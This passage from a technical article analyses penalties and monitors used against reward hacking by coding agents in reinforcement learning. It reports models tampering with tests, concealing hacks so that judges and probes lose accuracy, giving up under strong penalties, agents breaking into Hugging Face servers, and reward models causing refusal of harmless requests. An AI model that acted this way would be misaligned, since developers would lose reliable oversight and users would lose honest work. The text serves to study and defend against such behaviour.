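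Screening gives weaker protection because the hacks that the monitor misses all earn the full reward, while the remaining honest answers earn p on average. Unless the monitor catches every hack, training reinforces those that remain. Screening can slow the growth of hacking, but it never makes hacks earn less than honest answers.

### Comparing the results with the threshold

If we count passing the tests as 1 unit of reward, the penalty in the December experiment was w = 1. A monitor that makes random errors with accuracy a has a detection rate of q = a and a false-flag rate of f = 1 − a, so q − f = 2a − 1. The original model solved about 20% of the training problems, and Wong and colleagues put the solve rate at about 35% by the time hacking usually emerges.

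| Monitor accuracy | q − f | Penalty needed at p = 20% | Penalty needed at p = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.63 |
| 50% | 0 | none works | none works |

A penalty of 1 should be enough with a perfect monitor, and it was. With the 90% monitor, the same penalty is at the threshold early in training and above it later, which fits the failure of one run out of three. Wong and colleagues make the same comparison in points. At a solve rate of 35%, hacking is worth 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The formulas give the same values once the 0.5 points for usable code are added.

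The results with the 70% monitor do not match the table. A penalty of 1 should have left hacking profitable, but hacking did not take hold in any of the three penalty runs. With so few runs, one failure at 90% accuracy and none at 70% could easily be chance. In a second round with ten runs per setting, Wong and colleagues found less hacking with more accurate simulated monitors, the direction expected from the threshold.

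Training may also fail to discover a hack that would raise expected reward. The original model tries the hack in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four training steps at 256 answers per step. If a monitor catches 90% of these attempts, the model gets the full reward for hacking only about once every 40 steps, or five times in a 200-step run. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing an exact target sentence. A model that initially did so about 3.5% of the time eventually learned the behaviour, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. The threshold describes which policy is best, so a model trained below it can still fail to learn the hack because it was rarely rewarded for hacking.

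#### The effect of comparing answers within a group

The training algorithm also changes the calculation. Wong and colleagues used GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average.

Suppose one answer in a group is a hack, the other 15 are honest failures, and there are no false flags. If the monitor misses the hack, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If the monitor catches it and the penalty w is 1, its reward is 0, the same as for the failures, so the group has no effect on training. Training therefore never discourages hacking on such problems, and strongly encourages it whenever the monitor misses a hack. If w is above 1, a caught hack's reward is 3.9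 standard deviations below the average, however large w is. Training then makes hacking less likely on average if the monitor catches more than half of all hacks.

This may explain why the run with the 90% monitor failed. The monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, and by step 100 about 20% of answers were hacks. Hacks received 0.8 points on average, more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would have lowered that average to −0.1.

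*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses group-normalised training when the reward is unreliable. In its model, each answer is good or bad and earns a reward of 0 or 1. If good answers earn a 1 more often than bad ones, bad answers gradually disappear, and errors in the reward only slow this down. If bad answers earn a 1 more often, they take over. Training runs on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards showed the same switch from improvement to decline.

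A loophole that always passes falls under the second case, since honest work passes only some of the time. If a flag cancels the reward instead of subtracting a penalty, every answer still earns 0 or 1, and the theory applies directly. In the coding example, an honest answer would then earn the reward with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and a tampered one with probability 0.2, so training would eliminate tampering. The theory assumes that the model cannot find answers on which the test or monitor is wrong especially often.

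#### Smaller penalties and easier problems

The second round also varied penalty size and problem difficulty. Penalties of half the reward for passing did not reduce hacking at all. The threshold predicts this, because even with a perfect monitor, the penalty must be at least 0.65 times that reward when the model solves 35% of the problems. Larger penalties and more frequent flags reduced hacking more.

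Making the problems easier reduces the gain from hacking. When the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems, every unmonitored run learned to hack. When it could solve 49%, 60% of runs did, and hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average. The threshold alone can't explain why the other 40% didn't learn to hack, since without a monitor hacking still increases expected reward on any problem that the model sometimes fails. The results changed little when Wong and colleagues extended the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps, so the easier problems probably did more than delay hacking.

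### When the model games the monitor

Results for realistic monitors were less encouraging in the second round, which used a probe trained on data from other tasks and a larger judge, Qwen3 235B. Each was set to flag about 5% of honest answers before training. When Wong and colleagues based penalties on these monitors, the model still learned to hack in most runs. The final models solved slightly more problems than the original model when trained with the judge, and slightly fewer when trained with the probe. Simulated monitors with random errors, even at 70% accuracy, did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

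The likely reason is that real errors follow patterns. A detection rate measured before training is an average over the hacks the model produces at that time, but the model can exploit any one kind of hack that the monitor usually misses. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of one kind of tampering and 10% of another, and f is still 0.05. To deter the second kind, the penalty must exceed 0.6/(0.10 − 0.05) = 12. This is above the limit of 8, so no penalty makes honest work best, even though the monitor may have looked highly accurate when almost all tampering was of the first kind.

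Penalising visible signs of hacking can teach a model to conceal it. In the first three runs with the judge, its accuracy fell by 43% during training. On the same answers, accuracy also fell by 30% to 34% for three other judges not used in training. A designer who replaces the judge after training may therefore recover only part of the lost accuracy.

Better monitors helped. Four judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Models trained with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen3 235B as the judge. A probe trained on examples of this hack also suppressed it effectively. The successful probe in the December round had been trained on such examples too, which probably explains much of the difference between the two rounds.

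Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, had similar success with a monitor built for one environment. They collected and labelled 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, then trained a monitor to detect shortcuts from the model's internal activations. When they used the monitor's score as a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model still produced honest, correct solutions, and the monitor remained accurate throughout training. This may be hard to repeat in environments without a large set of labelled hacks.

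A stronger penalty also gives the model more reason to game the monitor. In one setting, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped solving problems and returned only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the model's attempts to lower the probe's score, though it resembles the behaviour of an agent that gives up when its penalty is too high.

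Screening gives the model less to learn from, because a flagged answer has no effect on training. With a probe, screening prevented the changes in the model's activations that made the probe less accurate under penalties. In some runs, the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

### Hacks that the monitor does not count

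An exact penalty reproduces a constraint on the cost that the designer measures. If the monitor cannot recognise some kind of hack, that hack keeps its full gain of 1 − p whatever w is. Raising w can make it more attractive, because false flags reduce the reward for honest work while the hack still earns 1. In the coding example, such a hack earns 0.6 more than honest work at w = 0 and 1.0 more at w = 8.

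The definition of a violation can leave out behaviour that the designer would want to discourage. For example, a monitor that counts only successful hacks ignores an agent that deletes one failing test while another still fails. That attempt earns nothing by itself, but an agent that keeps trying will sometimes succeed. Jiang and colleagues trained some monitors only on successful hacks and others on all attempts, then tested how often each gave a shortcut attempt a higher score than an honest answer to the same problem. In problems with editable tests, the first group did so between 13% and 65% of the time, and the second at least 96% of the time.

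Developers have reported some hacks that would be hard to list in advance. Wong and colleagues mention an Anthropic model that cheated on machine-learning tasks by using the test data, and OpenAI agents that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A monitor for replaced test functions would not have flagged either of these hacks.

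An uncounted hack may also do damage beyond earning false reward. In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models that learned to hack also became misaligned in other ways. Penalties based on a ground-truth monitor were effective at preventing this wider misalignment. Unlike the Qwen3-4B experiment, that study first primed the model to hack, so it provides little evidence about how readily models discover hacks by themselves.

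### Penalising the hacking part of a reward

When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, hacking often means exploiting features that the reward model overvalues, such as length or excessive caution. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to find these features and penalise them directly. Their method starts from a language model that has already gone through preference training:

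1. Compare its responses with those of the earlier version, and train a new reward model that explains the difference.
2. Split the new reward into a sum of contributions from thousands of separate features.
3. Use about 100 to 500 known examples of hacking to find features that contribute unusually much to the reward of hacked responses.
4. Call the total from these features R_hack and the rest R_clean, and train the language model again.

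Three versions of the last step correspond to methods from earlier sections. One maximises R_clean alone. Another maximises R_clean − ηR_hack, with a fixed weight η. The third uses multiplier ascent to maximise R_clean while limiting the average of R_hack, usually to 10–20% of its original value.

The full reward is R_clean + R_hack, so maximising R_clean alone is the same as applying a linear penalty of 1 per unit of R_hack. This cancels the gain from hacking but doesn't discourage it. The fixed-weight version applies a penalty of 1 + η, so each unit of R_hack causes a net loss of η.

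Beigi and colleagues tested the methods on three kinds of hacking, two of which are shown in the table. In the first, a separate reward model stands in for true quality, and hacking is the amount by which the measured reward exceeds the true one. In the second, the model refuses harmless requests because the reward model gives cautious answers higher scores.

| Training objective | Measured reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
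|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Original reward with a KL penalty | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| R_clean only | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Fixed penalty on R_hack | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Constraint on R_hack | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The fixed penalty and the constraint performed almost equally well, and both did better than removing R_hack. We would expect this from the theory when the fixed weight happens to be close to the right multiplier. Beigi and colleagues value the constraint mainly because it avoids a search for η. They also say it guarantees that hacking stays below the limit once training converges, but that guarantee covers only the average of R_hack, and plain multiplier ascent doesn't always converge.

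The method also needs examples of each kind of hacking to find the features responsible. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated hacks. Features that the examples don't reveal stay in R_clean, and training continues to reward them.

### Gradient regularisation as an alternative

A designer can also try to prevent hacking without defining violations at all. The KL penalty is one such method, but it discourages useful changes too. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose another. They argue that many hacks are sharp peaks of the measured reward, where a small change in the response makes the reward collapse. For instance, a judge may give a wrong answer a high score only because of some specific formatting. Their method therefore favours policies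 near which the reward changes slowly, by maximising

J_r(π) − γ‖∇J_r(π)‖²

Here ∇J_r is the gradient of expected reward with respect to the network's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the regularisation. The algorithm estimates the effect of the added term by computing the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once after a small step in the gradient's direction. In one experiment this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

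One test trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems, using an easily fooled model of the same size to judge its answers. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems. Without regularisation, it learned to exploit the judge, and its true accuracy fell to 1.9%. Its accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In preference training, gradient regularisation also beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes tested. For the largest model, the win rate was 59.2% with gradient regularisation and 52.8% with the KL penalty.

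Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour a wrong answer if the reward around it is flat, and could then cause reward hacking. They did not observe this in their experiments. Their mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions with a meaningful distance between them, which text doesn't have.

Test tampering may be a flat hack of this kind, because many different ways of disabling the tests earn the same full reward. Suppose the coding agent's share of tampering is x = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a single parameter. The gradient of its expected reward with respect to z is 0.6x(1 − x), which is zero when the agent never tampers and when it always does. Gradient regularisation therefore does not penalise constant tampering, which remains the best policy for every γ.

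The method could still help by changing the path of training. With γ = 10, an agent that starts by tampering on 1% of tasks and improves in small steps would stop at about 13%, because it would have to pass through policies with larger gradients to go further. An agent that starts at 60% would continue to 100%.

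## Choosing the form and size of a penalty for a training reward

A designer can use these results to choose a training reward that fits a given rule. Ramirez and colleagues suggest first deciding whether the rule is a preference or a requirement. A fixed penalty is enough for a preference, such as shorter code, but the form of the penalty for a requirement depends on how strictly the rule applies.

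| Rule | Form of penalty | Size |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | fixed penalty for each violation | above the threshold, but small enough for the agent to learn its task |
| At most d violations on average | hinge on the measured average, or an adaptive multiplier | hinge weight above λ*; an adaptive multiplier finds its own value |
| At most d violations in every episode | penalty only in episodes that exceed d, with the running total in the state | above a threshold that depends on the gain from violations |

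With a KL penalty, violations never reach exactly zero, but a fixed linear penalty can then meet an average budget.

A zero-tolerance rule also needs a cost that is never negative. In the earlier language model example, harmless responses had a cost of −4 and harmful ones +6, so a limit of 0 on the average allowed 40% of responses to be harmful. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) prevents this offsetting by setting the cost to zero wherever the constraint holds. Harmless responses would then have a cost of 0, and a limit of 0 would allow no harmful ones. The method penalises the remaining costs with both a multiplier and a squared term. If all violations are the same size, the two terms add up to one fixed penalty, so the squared term matters only when they vary.

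### A limit in every episode

Suppose again that a project has twenty tasks and that the coding agent may tamper with at most one of them. As in the earlier example with batches of ten tasks, the state has to include a running total. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, build the penalty around this total:

1. While the total cost is within the limit, leave the reward unchanged.
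2. On the step that takes the total over the limit, subtract λ times the whole total so far.
3. On every later step, subtract λ times the new cost.

The method penalises an episode only if it exceeds the limit, and the penalty is then λ times the episode's total cost. It also divides each step's penalty by that step's discount weight, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. A Lagrangian applies λ to every unit of cost in every episode.

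A linear penalty would again make the coding agent tamper with either all twenty tasks in a project or none. But if the penalty applies only to projects over the limit, tampering with all twenty gives a net reward of 20 × (0.6 − λ), while tampering with one gives 0.6. Any λ above 0.57 makes the agent tamper with exactly one task per project.

In a variant of the method, the penalty for an episode over the limit is λ times the excess only. The threshold for λ is then 0.6, whatever the limit. In the original version, a higher limit lowers the threshold, because an episode that exceeds the limit is also penalised for the tampering within it. If the limit were ten tasks per project, any λ above 0.3 would be enough.

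Jiang and colleagues compare their penalty with a Lagrangian in an example with three routes to a goal. Two routes have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and the cost limit is 4. The agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. As they raised λ, the Lagrangian first produced a safe policy at λ = 2.6, while their penalty did so at λ = 1.1. Both policies take the third route 80% of the time and have an average reward of 4. The paper gives their average cost as 3.8, but the listed costs imply 3.4.

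The example also shows a drawback of penalising individual episodes when the designer wants to limit only the average cost. The agent could take the expensive routes half the time, which would bring the average cost to exactly 4 and the average reward to 5.5. With the penalty on individual episodes, the average reward is 1.5 lower. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps the average cost within the limit, but not that the resulting policy is the best one under that limit.

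Their formula for a sufficient λ can also be far too cautious. It takes the most reward the agent could gain by ignoring the limit and divides it by the smallest slack that episodes within the limit can leave on average. A coding agent that tampers with exactly one task in every project leaves no slack, so the formula gives no finite value, even though the true threshold is 0.57. Trying a few values may work better. In a grid world, penalties of 1, 5 and 10 all gave good results, while 0.001 was little better than no penalty.

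An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent exceeds its budget. This enforces the limit strictly, but an agent that explores at random will sometimes exceed the budget, so its average reward is minus infinity whatever else it does. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks the accumulated cost, but keeps the modified reward bounded because its guarantees on reward and constraint violations require it.

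If a running total comes from an imperfect monitor, an agent that can see the total can tell which of its violations the monitor missed. A designer may therefore want to keep the total out of the agent's input and let the agent rely on its own record of what it has done.

### Blocking the action

If a designer can identify a forbidden action in advance, they can block it instead of penalising it. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compares the two approaches in a small strategy game. The agent had to harvest resources, but most of the commands it could issue were invalid, for instance because they selected an empty square. A random choice of unit was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and only 0.35% on the largest. In some runs, the researchers applied a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid command. In others,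 they used a mask, which reduces the probability of selecting an invalid unit to practically zero.

| Map size | Reward with the best penalty | Reward with a penalty of 1 | Reward with a mask | Reward after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

With a penalty of 1, the agent stopped selecting invalid units on every map except the largest, but it harvested almost nothing. This is similar to how the coding agent gives up when penalties are too large.

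The main weakness of blocking, shown in the last column, is that a masked action never happens, so training gives the agent no reason to avoid it. The agents began to choose invalid units again once the mask was removed. Similarly, a coding agent trained with read-only test files may tamper with tests when it works in a repository where it can edit them. The developer can keep the block in place after training, or penalise attempts to get around it.

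Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that penalising an action in states where it is invalid can also make it rare in unvisited states where it is valid, because the same network parameters control its probability in both. A coding agent penalised for editing tests might therefore become less likely to edit them when a user asks it to.

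Developers of coding agents now block many shortcuts. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a system for training agents, disabled Git commands and restricted network access after agents had used both to find the original fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) isolates and restores protected test files in its training environments, so an agent's changes cannot affect its score. With this safeguard, tampering in the coding example would gain nothing, and the designer would not need to penalise it.

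Developers can block only the shortcuts they have found. Before training its MiMo-V2.6 models, Xiaomi ran a separate "hack agent" that searched the environments for exploits. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the agent found many that had not appeared in earlier training and that the existing clean-up had missed. The developers closed these and ran the agent again, repeating this until it found no more. They still audited the models' behaviour during training, because a model may find shortcuts that the hack agent did not.

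### Paying nothing for flagged outputs

Another option is to set the reward of every flagged output to zero. In the coding example, tampering then earns 1 − q on average and honest work earns 0.4(1 − f), where q and f are again the monitor's detection and false-flag rates. With f = 0.05, honest work earns more if the monitor catches more than 62% of tampering.

This approach has no penalty size to choose, and because the reward can't fall below zero, honest work is never worse than giving up. But it is a weak deterrent on hard tasks. At an honest pass rate of 10%, the monitor would have to catch more than 90.5% of tampering to deter it, and at 5%, more than 95%. A larger penalty could make up for a lower detection rate, but here the loss from a flag can't exceed the reward for passing.

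During the training of MiMo-V2.6, a grading agent compared several attempts at the same task and set the reward to zero when it could confirm that a solution depended on a leaked answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, though this excludes any hacks the grader missed. It is hard to say how much the zero rewards contributed, because cleaning up the environments had already removed many opportunities to hack.

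### Ranking objectives

A designer can also avoid choosing a weight by ranking the objectives, so that the agent first minimises violations and then maximises reward among the policies that achieve that minimum. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives two kinds of algorithm for this. One estimates the safety and reward of each action, keeps the actions within a small tolerance of the safest, and picks the most rewarding of those. The other uses Lagrange multipliers to keep safety close to the best level found so far while improving the reward.

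Ranking is useful when a designer wants as few violations as possible but doesn't know how few the agent can achieve. A budget can be impossible to meet, but a policy with the fewest violations always exists, at least when there are finitely many states and actions.

An imperfect monitor makes strict ranking risky. In the coding example, an agent that puts avoiding flags first would give up on every task, as it does when the budget for flags is zero. A tolerance of 0.05 flags per task would allow it to work honestly, but that tolerance is effectively a budget. Skalse and colleagues found a similar problem with one of the ranked algorithms they tested. In a grid with unsafe squares and some random movement, it was the safest of the methods compared but never earned any reward. Two other ranked methods earned the highest rewards in the same grid and were about as safe as most of the alternatives.

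The guarantees are also limited. Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge, but for the action-ranking kind the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions, and a designer can't know that difference in advance. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes earlier approaches to ranked objectives as heuristics without guarantees, some of which fail to reach the goal.

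### One penalty for tasks of different difficulty

Suppose the designer chooses a fixed flag penalty w and the training set contains four kinds of task. The monitor flags 80% of tampering and 5% of honest outputs. The formulas from the previous section give the range of penalties that makes honest work best on each kind of task. The last three columns show the agent's best choice at particular penalties.

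| Honest pass rate | Range that makes honest work best | w = 1 | w = 1.5 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.13 to 18 | honest work | honest work | honest work |
| 40% | 0.8 to 8 | honest work | honest work | honest work |
| 10% | 1.2 to 2 | tampering | honest work | giving up |
| 5% | none | tampering | giving up | giving up |

A penalty between 1.2 and 2 works for every kind of task except the hardest. The choice within this range depends on whether missed detections or false flags are more likely to increase. If the detection rate fell to 60% during training, tasks with a 10% pass rate would need a penalty above 1.64, so 1.8 would still work but 1.5 would not. If the false-flag rate rose to 6%, the upper limit would fall to 1.67, and 1.8 would be too high.

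The hardest tasks need a monitor that flags fewer honest outputs. At a 5% pass rate, no penalty would work if the monitor still flagged 5% of honest outputs, even if it caught all tampering. Halving the false-flag rate to 2.5% would allow a penalty between about 1.23 and 2 for these tasks, and a penalty of 1.5 would then suit all four kinds of task.

The designer can also change the tasks, by replacing the hardest ones or by providing hints that raise the honest pass rate. Wong and colleagues found that, even among models that learned to hack, those trained on easier problems later solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems than those trained on hard ones.

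Another solution is to apply the penalty only to flagged outputs that pass the tests. Giving flagged outputs no reward is the special case w = 1. The expected reward is p(1 − fw) for honest work, where p is the honest pass rate, and 1 − qw for tampering. Any w between 1/q and 1/f, here 1.25 and 20, makes the expected reward negative for tampering and positive for honest work, however hard the task is. The calculation assumes that the monitor flags honest solutions at the same rate whether they pass or fail. The drawback is that failed attempts to tamper go unpunished.

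If false flags are common, it may be better to drop flagged outputs from training than to penalise them. Wong and colleagues tested this in an environment where a model answered medical questions and could earn half the full reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Their initial probe-based penalty did not reduce this behaviour. They then made the probe more sensitive, replaced the hardest questions and dropped flagged answers. On test data, the more sensitive probe caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of other answers. Sycophantic answers still fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by only 1.2 points.

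### What to measure during training

The calculations above use pass rates and error rates that change as the agent learns, so the designer has to keep measuring them.

| Measurement | Reading | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate on held-out tasks | higher than the rate measured in training | the monitor misses some violations, or the agent follows the rule only on familiar tasks |
| Rate of refusals and empty or useless answers | rises while flags fall | the penalty is too large for the harder tasks, or the agent is gaming the monitor |
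| Multiplier | settles above zero | the budget restricts the agent, and the multiplier estimates the reward gained by loosening it |
| Multiplier | keeps rising while violations stay constant | the budget is infeasible, or the cost signal is flawed |
| Multiplier | falls to zero while held-out violations continue | the monitor no longer detects what the agent does |
| Monitor accuracy on the current policy | detection rate falls | the required penalty has risen |
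| Gain from the best known hack, after penalties | positive | the penalty is too small, or the loophole has to be closed |

To measure violations on held-out tasks, the designer needs a stricter check than the training reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes models trained on 1,461 programming problems with an evaluator that they could fool. The researchers held out 163 problems and used a strict evaluator only for auditing. The difference between the two evaluators' pass rates directly estimates false reward. In the coding example, the lenient pass rate is 0.4 + 0.6x and the strict one is 0.4(1 − x), so the difference is x, the share of tasks with tampering.

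An agent can also stop solving problems without refusing to answer, like the models that returned only wrong answers under a strong penalty. Wong and colleagues classed a model as degenerate if it solved fewer than half as many problems as it did before training.

Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the agent cannot satisfy the constraint. The designer can look for the reason by inspecting a sample of flagged outputs. If most are honest, the cost signal is at fault, and the budget must at least be large enough to allow for the false flags until the monitor improves. If most are real violations, the task may be impossible without them, or the agent may not have found an honest solution yet.

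The monitor's accuracy has to be measured on recent outputs of the model in training. In another of Wong and colleagues' environments, a model wrote biographies and could earn more reward by inventing details. Their probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its own data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training.

Small samples give especially misleading estimates of the false-flag rate. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 100 honest outputs could easily give an estimate of 3% or 7%. The highest usable penalty at a 10% pass rate would then appear to be 3.3 or 1.4 instead of 2. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error falls from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.7.

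The designer should calculate the gain from each known hack separately. At w = 1.5, tampering that the monitor catches 80% of the time earns −0.2 on average. A variant that it catches only 10% of the time earns 0.85, which is more than honest work earns even on tasks with a 90% pass rate.
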